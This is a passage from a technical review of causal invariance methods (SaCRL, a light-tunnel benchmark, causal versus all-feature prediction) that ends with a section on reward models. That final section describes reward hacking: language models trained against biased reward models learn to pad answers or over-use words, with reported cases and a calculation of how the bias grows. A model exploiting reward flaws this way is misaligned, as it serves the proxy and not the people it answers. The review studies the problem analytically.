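To measure violations, they use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares two tables of similarities. For n patients, the table K gives the similarity of each pair's representations, for instance exp(−distance²/2σ²). The table L has a 1 for each pair from the same hospital and a 0 for every other pair. Then

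HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²,

where H subtracts the row and column averages. The result is the average product of matching entries in the two adjusted tables. It is large when patients with similar representations tend to come from the same hospital. Suppose there are four patients, two at each hospital, and two completely dissimilar representations. If each hospital has its own representation, HSIC is 0.25. If each hospital has one patient of each kind, it is 0.

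HSIC measures the violation of marginal invariance directly. For conditional invariance, Behnam and Wang predict both the representation and the hospital from the label, then apply HSIC to the prediction errors. For predictive invariance, they predict the label and the hospital from the representation and again apply HSIC to the errors.

The proof that this works assumes the prediction errors have the same distribution for every input value. A yes-or-no diagnosis violates this assumption. When the predicted probability of disease is 90%, the error is either 0.1 or −0.9, but when it is 50%, the error is either 0.5 or −0.5. The proof therefore does not cover ordinary classification tasks, including those in the image experiments.

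If V_k is the violation of condition k, its weight is

α_k = exp(−β V_k) / Σ_j exp(−β V_j).

If three graphs have violations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, their weights are 35%, 33% and 32% when β = 1, and 98%, 2% and 1% when β = 50. SaCRL raises β gradually during training so that noisy early estimates don't determine which graph is chosen. The objective adds a smooth version of the smallest violation to the prediction error in the worst half of the environments. After training, SaCRL selects the graph with the smallest violation.

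### Results on simulated data, digits and photographs

Behnam and Wang simulated data from each graph, with three environments and ten features. SaCRL selected the intended graph in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 examples and at least 95% with 5,000. On confounded-descendant data with 2,000 examples, its accuracy rose from 71.5% with two environments to 96.5% with four.

However, their printed equations do not always match the graphs. In the confounded-outcome data, the feature that should have the same distribution in every environment has a different amount of noise in each. The label depends on that feature in the same way everywhere, so the feature satisfies predictive invariance instead of marginal invariance. If the code follows the equations, choosing the "correct" graph for these data does not show that SaCRL found the right condition.

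They also built five tests from published causal networks of medical and biological variables. SaCRL chose the right graph in 75% to 95% of the 20 runs on each. None of the five was anti-causal, so these tests did not cover the case of symptoms. The researchers meant to keep only tests in which the competing condition failed by more than five standard deviations of the level expected by chance, but they list the hardest test at 4.2.

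On Colored MNIST, with the same colour proportions as before, SaCRL reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM. CIRCE, a method that enforces conditional invariance, scored 10.3%, about what a rule based only on colour would score. Even SaCRL scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it still relied on colour. IRM reached 66.9% in its original experiment.

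SaCRL selected the anti-causal graph in 92% of these runs, which Behnam and Wang count as correct. But the two training environments have the same digits and the same proportions of labels, so the digit's shape satisfies all three conditions and cannot be used to tell which graph is right. About half of the pictures are red in both environments, so colour alone satisfies marginal invariance, and a model that used only colour could in principle avoid SaCRL's penalty almost entirely. Wang and Veitch, who also classify Colored MNIST as anti-causal, found that IRM fails on a simpler version when the label proportions differ between environments.

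The images came from three collections with four environments each. In PACS, for example, the environments are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the environment left out of training.

| Collection | Ordinary training | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| VLCS | 74.3 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| OfficeHome | 56.5 | 56.1 | 59.6 |

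SaCRL had the highest accuracy in all 12 environments. But Behnam and Wang chose its penalty weight by accuracy in the test environment, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept comparisons made this way as valid. Behnam and Wang also trained only the last layers of the network. When they trained the whole network and tested it on the photos in PACS, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training averaged 85.7% over the four PACS environments and CSG 88.0%, so SaCRL's 64.3% is an improvement only within a restricted set-up.

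### Are there only three graphs?

Behnam and Wang call the three graphs exhaustive under two "mild conditions": the learner observes only the input, the label and the environment, and the environment acts through hidden confounders without directly changing the relationship between input and label. They argue that the arrow must run either from input to label or from label to input, and that confounding can take two forms when it runs from input to label.

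This leaves out the possibility that there is no arrow between them, as with Behnam and Wang's own biomarker. Suppose a gene is present in 20% of patients at one hospital and 60% at the other. The biomarker is positive in 90% of people with the gene and 10% of those without it. The disease occurs at the same rates, independently of the biomarker given the gene. The biomarker is then positive in 26% of patients at one hospital and 58% at the other, which violates marginal invariance. Among patients with a positive biomarker, 65% have the disease at one hospital and 84% at the other, which violates predictive invariance. Because the biomarker and the disease have the same probabilities, the share of ill patients with a positive biomarker is also 65% and 84%, which violates conditional invariance. All three invariances therefore fail even though both of Behnam and Wang's conditions hold.

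LaCIM and CSG use this kind of graph, in which a hidden factor affects both the input and the label. The problem does not arise in Wang and Veitch's theorem that there are only three families, because their definition does not let the hidden confounder affect both the stable features and the label in this way. They leave open how often real shifts meet their definition.

Data can also come from selection, for instance when a hospital's records include only people who were ill or old. Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, simulated shifts caused by selection, by confounding and by a direct causal link. They made a representation independent of a recorded attribute, either across all examples or only among examples with the same label. Independence among examples with the same label worked better for selection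 and the direct link, while independence across all examples worked better for confounding. A process outside the three graphs may therefore still need one of the three conditions.

One can also learn the graph instead of choosing it from a list. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that two additional, sufficiently different environments are enough to do this, but only if there are no hidden common causes and the causal mechanisms are invertible.

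Behnam and Wang acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover feedback loops, several confounders or direct effects of the environment. As a safeguard, SaCRL tests whether even the smallest violation of its three conditions is larger than chance would produce. On PACS it was, whichever environment they left out, so none of the conditions held exactly. The selected graph also changed with the training data, from confounded-descendant when photos or cartoons were left out to anti-causal when paintings or sketches were. Treating the selected graph as an explanation of how pictures get their labels would therefore give two conflicting accounts of the same task.

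The safeguard was less reliable in a simulation where the input and label influenced each other. When the influence was slightly stronger in one direction, the test usually detected that no condition held. When it was equal in both directions, the case furthest from any of the three graphs, the average p-value was 0.18, which is not normally low enough to signal a problem. The three weights were still spread out, at about 42%, 42% and 16%, so a user who looked at them might have noticed the problem.

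## A light tunnel with known causal factors

Causal representation learning, the wider field to which LaCIM belongs, aims to recover the hidden causal factors behind raw data. Photographs and patient records don't come with a list of these factors, so tests on such data mostly measure how well a model predicts. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a physical experiment in which they set the causes themselves, so researchers can compare the factors a method recovers with the true ones.

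The apparatus is a tunnel with a lamp at one end, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera behind them. The experimenters set the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs (R, G and B) and the angles of the two filters (θ₁ and θ₂). Besides the camera images, the tunnel records the current the lamp draws, the light level at three positions, and a noisy reading of each angle.

Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to R, G and B until the camera overexposes, and the filters scale the light by about cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). This dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, so it is the same for 10° and 40° as for 20° and 50°. A model therefore has to use other traces, such as reflections from the filters' frames, to recover the individual angles. The images do contain enough information to predict the settings accurately. Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on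 5,000 images labelled with the true settings, which the methods under test did not have. The network predicted the settings of new images with an R² of 0.976, where 1 is perfect.

### Scoring the factors and the graph

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the paired average that Sun and colleagues used to score their simulation:

MCC = max over pairings π of (1/d) Σ_j |corr(true factor j, learned number π(j))|,

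where d is the number of factors. Suppose red has correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 with two learned numbers, and green has correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. Pairing red with the second number and green with the first gives an MCC of 0.85. Reordering or rescaling the learned numbers doesn't change the score.

As in that simulation, a high MCC can hide a failure when the true factors are correlated. If red and green have a correlation of 0.8 and both learned numbers are copies of red, the MCC is 0.9, although the model has learned nothing about green beyond what can be predicted from red.

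The structural Hamming distance (SHD) compares the learned causal graph with the true one by counting the arrows that appear in only one of them, so a reversed arrow counts twice. Gamella and colleagues kept as many arrows in the learned graph as in the true one, so each misplaced arrow adds 2 to the distance. This requires knowing the true number of arrows, which a user with real data would not know.

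### The contrastive method and noise

Contrastive methods learn by distinguishing data from different environments. The method tested here, from a 2023 paper by Buchholz and colleagues, assumes that the factors influence one another linearly, with normally distributed noise, and that each environment changes a single factor. In theory it allows for additive noise in the images, but its implementation assumes that the factors determine each image exactly.

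Gamella and colleagues chose the tunnel's settings to match the assumptions about the factors. They collected 10,000 images without intervention and 10,000 more for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the average of one factor. They repeated the test with images from a simulator, a small neural network that always produces the same image for the same five settings. The table gives averages over five runs.

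| Images | MCC (higher is better) | SHD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 ± 0.054 | 7.6 ± 0.9 |
| Simulated | 0.891 ± 0.005 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |

On the simulated images, the method misplaced one arrow in every run. On the real images, judging by the average and spread, it misplaced four arrows in four of the runs and three in the other. The graphs it learned from the real images also differed greatly from run to run. Across 54 combinations of training settings, the recovery score on the tunnel data never exceeded 0.36.

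The researchers suspect that noise is the cause, because the simulator has none. In the tunnel, the lamp dims its LEDs by switching them on and off 2,000 times a second. This flicker interacts with the camera, and the sensors add errors. To separate the factors, the method has to detect what each intervention changed, and the researchers suggest that noise may leave too little statistical power for this.

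That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate noise. The simulator also smooths out fine detail, including some of the reflections from the filters' frames. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show whether noise alone is enough to cause the failure.

### Two methods that also failed in simulation

Multiview methods use several recordings of the same event. Gamella and colleagues tested one by Yao and colleagues, which assumes that each recording is a smooth, invertible function of some of the factors. For any two recordings, the method should recover their shared factors as a block and discard the others.

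The method received the same 60,000 observations, with the images as one view, the current and four light readings as another, and each angle sensor as a separate view. The researchers also specified which of its learned numbers should hold the shared factors. Comparing the images with the current and light readings should recover the three colours, and it largely did. With one of the settings they tried, the R² was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue. The R² was 0.32 and 0.64 for the two angles, even though the current and light readings don't depend on them. This need not count against the method, because the experimenters had made the angles correlate with the colours.

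With the same settings, comparing the images with an angle sensor gave an R² of only about 0.38 for the shared angle. This should have been easier, since the sensor's reading is almost a linear function of the angle. The network that processed the sensor reading worked, but the one that processed the images missed the angle. That image network reached an R² of 0.993 when the researchers trained it with the true angles as labels, so it was capable of extracting them, but the multiview training did not lead it to do so. Performance on simulated data was about the same.

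The temporal method, CITRIS, assumes that each factor depends only on the factors' values at the previous time step and that the user knows which factor, if any, the experimenters intervened on at each step. Its theory allows for noisy observations. Gamella and colleagues gave it a sequence of 80,000 observations. Red and the first filter's angle wandered at random, green moved towards red's previous value, and blue moved towards green's. The second filter turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps, the experimenters set one randomly chosen factor to a random value.

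CITRIS assigns its learned numbers to the factors. On new data with independent factors, the numbers assigned to a factor predicted it with an average R² of only 0.09 for real images and 0.12 for simulated ones. Numbers not assigned to a factor should have predicted it with an R² close to zero, but the highest was 0.62 for real images and 0.64 for simulated ones. Neither doubling the training time nor fixing the assignment in advance helped.

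Noise cannot fully explain the results of the multiview method and CITRIS. The data may have violated the assumptions of the methods' theorems, or training may not have found the solution that the theorems describe. Gamella and colleagues could not separate these causes. They reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers and consulted the methods' authors, which makes a simple programming error less likely.

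If a model based its prediction on a number labelled "red" that mixed several factors, even a faithful explanation would mislead a user about what that number measured.

### What the tunnel would test in LaCIM

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, but not LaCIM. Their datasets also lack the kind of label LaCIM needs. One could add a label made up of three slightly noisy readings of the LED settings. The colours would then be the causal factor S, and the filter angles would be the non-causal factor Z.

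LaCIM's theorem requires additive noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the factors. In the tunnel, the filters change the relative strength of the lamp's flicker and the sensor noise. Suppose, for simplicity, that the flicker varies brightness by 2% and the sensor adds an error of 1 unit at any brightness. With parallel filters and a brightness of 200, their combined spread is about 4.1 units. Turning one filter by 60° lowers the brightness to 50 and the spread to about 1.4. Taking logarithms would make the flicker additive, but not the sensor error. The theorem's proof begins by dividing out a noise term common to all images, which the tunnel's images don't have.

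Two of LaCIM's requirements on the image function would also cause difficulty. The function must be invertible, which it is in principle because different settings always produce different images, but noise can hide the subtle differences. It must also have smooth derivatives, but a pixel's brightness abruptly stops increasing when the pixel is overexposed.

LaCIM might still work despite this. In Sun and colleagues' simulation, the amount of noise also depended on the factors, and LaCIM recovered S fairly well.

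In the existing data, the factors influence one another, whereas LaCIM attributes their correlations to a hidden confounder. Shifting only a factor's average also doesn't let the theorem separate the individual numbers within S or Z, although changing its variance might. The experimenters could avoid both problems by drawing new settings from LaCIM's own graph. If the method then worked on simulated images but failed on real ones, the likely cause would be the image function or the noise.

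That flexibility also limits what the tunnel can show, because people chose the causal relationships between the factors. The camera and the light are real, but the benchmark cannot test whether natural causes follow the same rules. Gamella and colleagues also stress that only failure is truly informative. A method that fails in such a simple system will probably fail in harder ones, but a method that succeeds may not work elsewhere.

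Later studies have used tunnel data for tasks in which the relevant variables are already measured and don't have to be found in images. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same benchmark data to predict a light reading from the LED settings while the filter angles are hidden. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) uses a different tunnel dataset to recover a causal graph among ten recorded quantities, without knowing which LED each intervention affected.

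### How much data and how many environments?

The contrastive method needs a separate intervention for every factor. Lee and colleagues' combined interventions can work with far fewer environments, provided the mixture is linear and noiseless.

The tunnel's colours can illustrate their method, since brightness is roughly linear in the colours when the filters are fixed and the camera is not overexposed. Suppose only red and green vary in one environment, and only red and blue in another. The images in each environment vary along two directions, and the one direction both environments share is the effect of red. Comparing other environments isolates the effects of green and blue.

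Holding each factor fixed in a different pair of environments is enough to meet Lee and colleagues' condition on the interventions. Four environments give six pairs, enough for the tunnel's five factors. With nine environments, each factor can instead be held fixed in a different set of four, and there are 126 such sets, enough for 100 factors. Recovering the graph also requires undisturbed data at two noise levels, with the noise changing by a different ratio for each factor.

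With n samples in total and p numbers in each observation, Lee and colleagues' bound on the average error in the recovered mixture is proportional to

√(r · log(pn) / n),

where r is the largest number of factors left free in any environment. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data, compared with 16 times under the earlier bound. To recover the graph, the weakest causal effect must also be larger than a threshold proportional to √(d² · log(pn) / n), so weak links between many factors require much more data.

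These guarantees do not extend to the real tunnel, where camera noise makes images vary in every direction even when most of the factors are fixed. The method ignores small variations caused by limited sampling, but the theorem does not cover noise in the observations.

Even choosing between a few causal graphs can require a very large sample if one relies on a theoretical guarantee. For SaCRL, the method that chooses among three graphs, Behnam and Wang prove that the probability of a wrong choice is at most δ when

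n ≥ (2048 κ⁴ / η²) · log(12/δ).

Here η is the margin by which the right graph fits better, and κ depends on the measure of similarity. With κ = 1, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 1.1 million examples. In simulations, SaCRL usually chose the right graph with 2,000 examples, so the bound is far too loose to use for deciding how much data to collect.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) considers the case where the features are already measured and a few labelled examples from the new environment are available. In its example, a model that predicts skin cancer in a new population could use only the causes of the disease, or it could also use a symptom whose link to the disease may have changed. Using only the causes is safer, but adding the symptom improves the prediction if its link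 is still the same.

For linear models, they prove that the new examples can identify the better set of features only if the difference in error, Δ, is large enough. The number of examples needed is proportional to 1/Δ. Picking the set with the lowest error on the new examples may require a number proportional to 1/Δ². Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.05 would require about 20 examples with their procedure and 400 with the simpler one.

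If the difference is too small, no algorithm can reliably benefit from knowing the candidate sets, even with unlimited data from the old environment. Larger shifts in the causal mechanisms tend to make the difference larger, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment differs greatly from the old one.

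## Causal features against all features in sixteen prediction tasks

We can't determine from theory how often environments differ enough for causal knowledge to improve predictions. Tables of records about people are good for testing this because their columns already have names, such as age or occupation, so researchers can choose the causes by hand instead of recovering hidden factors from pixels. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt did this for 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, models that used all available features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both in the training environments and in a new one.

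### Sorting the features and training the models

Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. Their longer list of "arguably causal" features also includes those whose effect is plausible but uncertain and those that may be both cause and effect. For a diabetes diagnosis, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is an effect. The table shows how many features each list contains in four of the tasks.

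| Task | Training environments | New environment | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Death in hospital | Patients not on Medicare | Patients on Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

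They trained about 42,000 models on these lists, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and several causal methods such as IRM and the AND-mask. For each method, they ran 50 trials to find good settings, which they judged on held-out data from the training environments. For each list, they kept the models that no other model beat on accuracy in both the training environments and the new one.

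### The size of the gaps

The advantage of using all features varies greatly between tasks. For income, accuracy in New England ranges from roughly 60% to 80% depending on the features, so using only the causal features lowers accuracy by at most about 20 points. For diabetes and unemployment, all predictors, from a constant guess to the full model, score within about one point of each other (82.5% to 83.5% and 95% to 96%). Accuracy is less informative when nearly everyone has the same label, but the findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

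*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for the same three kinds of list but doesn't name the tasks behind them. With XGBoost, a popular tree method, accuracy in the new environment was 69.9% for the causal features, 76.7% for the arguably causal ones and 77.0% for all features. Using all features gave higher accuracy than using only the causal ones with each of the five methods tested. With three of the five, though, the arguably causal features beat the full set by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

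Nastl and Hardt found that in seven tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy under distribution shift than models using only causal features. The causal models had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where they simply predicted the more common outcome. In Reddy and colleagues' XGBoost results, accuracy dropped 11.3 points with the causal features and 8.2 points with all features.

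However, the drop is a poor measure of invariance. Always predicting the most common answer to the income question loses 7.7 points in New England because the proportion of high earners is different there, even though that rule uses no features whose link to income could change. In seven of the 16 tasks, models based on the causal list did little more than predict the majority label, so they would show much of this kind of drop too.

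None of the methods that search for invariant features improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks with enough training environments to run them. Algorithms that infer causes from data usually found none, and some of the causes they did find were wrong. One listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Another, in a trial on 1,000 records, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

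### When a stable cue wins

A small calculation shows how inaccurate an unstable cue must become before a model does better by ignoring it. Suppose two labels are equally common and two cues are independent given the label. The stable cue is right 75% of the time everywhere, and the unstable cue is right 90% of the time in training. When they disagree, the odds favour the unstable cue by 3 to 1 (90/10 divided by 75/25). A model trained on both cues therefore always follows the unstable one, as with the dogs on grass, so its accuracy in a new environment equals that cue's accuracy there. A model that uses only the stable cue is more accurate only if the unstable cue's accuracy falls below 75%. At 80%, the model that uses both has lost ten points and the stable model has lost none, but the model that uses both is still five points more accurate. At 10%, as with colour in the coloured digits,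 the stable model is 65 points more accurate.

### Were the shifts too mild?

Defenders of causal prediction can reply that it is meant for severe shifts. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make this point in a direct response to Nastl and Hardt. They simulated data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, using all features was better. When it changed to −1, using x alone was better.

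The break-even point lies between these two cases. If x and r are independent, the noise has variance 1 and b·r has variance v, the expected squared errors are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²·v,

x alone: 1 + s²·v.

The full model is better as long as s is above 0.5, so dropping r helps only if the link between r and y loses more than half its strength. The formula also makes r a direct input to y, which is an odd way to represent non-causal features. The simulation shows that a stable predictor can beat an unstable one, but the result would be the same if r were a cause whose effect had reversed.

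Nastl and Hardt had themselves tested shifts of varying severity, but only in simulation. They generated causes, effects and spurious features of a label, then shifted one kind of variable at a time by increasing amounts. Using all features remained best unless the shift was large and confined to the label's effects.

Their real data also provide indirect evidence on this question. If some feature had fallen below its break-even point, leaving it out should have improved accuracy in the new environment. They tried 500 random subsets of the features in 14 tasks, and subsets beat the full set in only one, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. The better subsets all left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is about as clear a cause of the answer as any in the study, so the exception doesn't favour causal features.

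These tasks therefore seem to contain few severe reversals, so the conclusion applies only to shifts of this kind. Nastl and Hardt mention a medical case where the outcome could be different. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records could recommend treating patients with asthma at home, without the aggressive care that had protected them.

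The study suggests that using all features works well because environments may differ mainly in how common each combination of features is. If the chance of each label for a given combination stays the same, the best classifier in one environment is also the best in every other.

### Were the causal lists incomplete?

The theoretical guarantee of invariance applies to the complete set of direct causes, and no survey records all of them. Machlanski and colleagues examined income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks with the largest gaps. Several features on the causal lists, such as race and place of birth for income, related differently to the label in the new environment, while many features outside the lists related to it almost as before. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the lists were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders.

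Because the measurements cover one feature at a time, they may also reflect differences in other features. If age and education both raise income, the proportion of high earners at a given age will be larger in a region with more graduates, even if neither effect differs between regions. Causal effects can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

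Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. They argue that a feature that neither causes the label nor results from it can bring a model closer to invariance, because it carries information about the missing variable. Suppose, for example, that among people of the same age and sex, 60% of those at small firms and 90% of those at large firms have a high income. Large firms employ 20% of these people in one region and 80% in another, but the data don't include firm size. The same age and sex then correspond to a 66% chance of a high income in the first region and an 84% chance in the second.

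If 90% of people at large firms and 10% of those at small firms have health insurance from their employer, then 81% of insured people have a high income in one region and 89% in the other. Among the uninsured, the shares are 61% and 69%. Adding insurance as a feature therefore shrinks the difference between regions from 18 points to about 8, although insurance has no effect on income. In Nastl and Hardt's data, removing employer insurance from the full feature set reduced accuracy in New England.

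Nastl and Hardt could test for mistakes in their lists but not for causes that nobody measured. They removed each causal feature in turn, and no shortened list beat the full set except in the task about students' answers. Adding any one of the excluded features to the arguably causal list left accuracy in the new environment about the same or improved it. Their lists may well miss important causes, but knowing this offers little practical help to someone who has only the recorded features. Kostin and colleagues similarly argue that invariant predictors often lose to ordinary training because the available environments usually don't reveal the invariant set and because even a correct set may predict poorly.

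### Effects of the label

A list of causes alone also leaves out effects of the label, such as symptoms. Nastl and Hardt tested whether these effects help in the five tasks where they could clearly identify some. On their own, the effects predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

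A faithful explanation of the income model that uses all features might cite a person's insurance, because the prediction depends on it. It would be a mistake to read this as advice, since buying insurance would change the prediction without raising the person's income. Restricting the model to causal features would make its explanations more plausible, but in many of these tasks it would then predict little beyond the majority answer, leaving little to explain.

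### Asking for more than invariance

A stable feature can still be of little use. Having four legs is a stable property of dogs, but cats have them too. A visible muzzle may be enough to identify a dog, but not every photograph of a dog shows one. Yang, Fang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter goal in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023). As in LaCIM, they assume that a hidden cause has the same link to the label everywhere. They look for features whose presence would produce the label and whose absence would prevent it.

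Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, use the same two words differently, for conditions under which a model can succeed in every environment. Necessary conditions include that the classifier be optimal in each training environment and that its representation keep all the information in the input about the invariant factor. Making representations look alike across environments can help a model generalize, but it can also destroy some of this information. Vuong and colleagues argue that this is why such methods often fail to beat ordinary training. They propose aligning representations only within subspaces, and report better results than existing methods in all their experiments.

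Their definition of success requires a classifier to be optimal in every environment, including those absent from its training data, which excludes the trade-off in the break-even example. In that example, following the unstable cue is optimal where the cue is right 90% of the time but not where it is right 60% of the time, so no classifier qualifies. Their causal graph avoids this problem by assuming that the unstable factor adds no information about the label once the causal factor is known.

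Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, measure necessity and sufficiency inside a trained model. An encoder turns each picture into several blocks of numbers, or segments. For each segment and training environment, they calculate two rates:

SF = share of wrong predictions when every other segment is replaced at random,

NC = share of correct predictions when only this segment is replaced at random.

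SF and NC should both be low. A segment's basic score is the negative sum of its highest SF and its highest NC across the training environments. A new classifier then uses only the segments with the highest scores.

The training set contained handwritten digits that were unaltered, noisy, blurred or low in contrast, and the test set used four other alterations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

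| Method | Rotated | Inverted colours | Thick strokes | Thin strokes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.8 | 9.8 | 90.7 | 38.4 | 57.9 |
| IRM | 97.2 | 38.3 | 97.4 | 55.7 | 72.2 |
| Best three segments | 95.5 | 85.4 | 94.7 | 75.8 | 87.4 |

On PACS, Cheng and Li trained on two of the four picture styles and tested on the other two. Their method averaged 91.4%, against 83.5% for ordinary training and 80.6% for IRM. On one of the six splits, a method that matches feature distributions scored 92.6% to their 91.4%, although they describe their method as the best on every split.

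The gains are large, but the tests change how pictures look without reversing a spurious link. There is also no comparison with randomly chosen segments, which would show how much the scores contribute.

The scores measure what the classifier depends on, which may be the wrong feature. Suppose one segment holds the stable cue from the break-even example and another holds the unstable cue, which is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another. If the classifier follows the unstable cue, keeping only the unstable segment gives an error of at most 20%, and replacing it leaves 50% of predictions correct, for a score of −0.7. The stable segment scores −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4, so the method would keep the unstable cue and discard the stable one. Cheng and Li prove that causal segments score higher, but they assume that the causal factors fully determine the label, which rules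 out a cue that is right only 75% of the time.

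## Reward models that ignore spurious features of an answer

Training a language model can produce the severe shifts that seem to be rare in survey data. Often the language model writes answers, a second model called a reward model scores them, and developers train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on a spurious feature such as length, training pushes the language model towards answers in which length no longer indicates quality.

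### How a small bias grows

A reward model learns from comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose careful answers tend to be longer, so people choose the longer answer in 62% of comparisons. A reward model that can measure length but not care will give long answers a bonus of about 0.5, since σ(0.5) is about 0.62. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which a hidden cause drives both quality and length. The simulated reward model receives only a noisy measure of quality, so it also gives weight to length, and padding an answer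 raises its score.

The language model then learns to maximize its average score minus β times the KL distance from its original behaviour. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the language model already answers as carefully as it can, but pads 2% of its answers with repetition. Training then increases the padding without making the answers more careful. With β = 0.1, the bonus for padding multiplies the odds of a padded answer by exp(5), or about 148, and the share of padded answers rises from 2% to 75%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 99.8%.

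*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of growth in practice. When one language model was trained with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences between counselling replies, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Another language model, trained to write stories, came to use the word "galactic" in almost all of them. In both cases the reward kept rising after quality on a separate benchmark had started to fall.

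A similar problem reached users of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. The words also spread to answers given without the Nerdy instruction, where the reward did not apply.

### Hidden variables and a surrogate

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, propose to separate the spurious part of a text before training the reward model. They assume that an invertible function g generates each text T, consisting of a prompt and an answer, from two sets of hidden variables:

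T = g(Z_C, Z_S).

A surrogate determines whether a variable belongs to Z_C or Z_S. The surrogate is an observed marker of the unwanted attribute, such as the answer's length or the presence of a certain phrase. Z_S contains the variables that depend on the surrogate, and Z_C is the largest set of variables independent of it. Z_C therefore corresponds to LaCIM's causal factor, and Z_S to its non-causal factor.

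In their main theorem, Ng and colleagues prove that the data determine Z_C as a block if the surrogate has a rich enough influence. Every set of hidden values with nonzero volume, except sets that restrict only Z_C, must differ in probability between at least two values of the surrogate. They state that a surrogate with only two values can be enough, whereas an earlier theorem required 2n + 1 values for n spurious variables.

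This condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose Z_C and Z_S are independent single numbers, each normally distributed with variance 1. Z_C always has mean 0, while Z_S has mean 0 for short answers and mean 1 for long ones. The probability that Z_S lies between 0 and 1 is then 34% for both kinds of answer, which violates the condition. The conclusion fails too, because the mixture

Z_C + (Z_S − 0.5)²

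has the same distribution for short and long answers. A model that used this mixture instead of Z_C could fit the data equally well, and its rewards would depend on Z_S while appearing independent of the surrogate. Intermediate lengths could rule out this particular mixture. But if the hidden variables are continuous and the surrogate takes a finite number of values, some set always violates the condition as stated.

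Another theorem needs no surrogate, but relies on differences between the people who compare answers. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and shows that the variables everyone uses can be recovered. If one person uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the shared ones are 3 and 4. People's weights must vary enough to span all the hidden variables, which in practice takes at least as many people as variables.

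The shared variables are the non-spurious ones, Z_C, only if everyone uses all of Z_C and no spurious variable is common to everyone. If everyone favours long answers, length is wrongly counted as non-spurious, and if one person ignores accuracy, accuracy is wrongly excluded. Ng and colleagues did not test this version on data.

### Learning the representation and the reward

Their method, CARD, first trains a variational autoencoder on the texts. BERT, an older language model, forms the basis of the encoder, and GPT-2 forms the basis of the decoder. The loss is

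reconstruction error + 0.1 · KL( q(Z | T) ‖ p(Z | surrogate) ) + 3 · HSIC(Z_C, surrogate).

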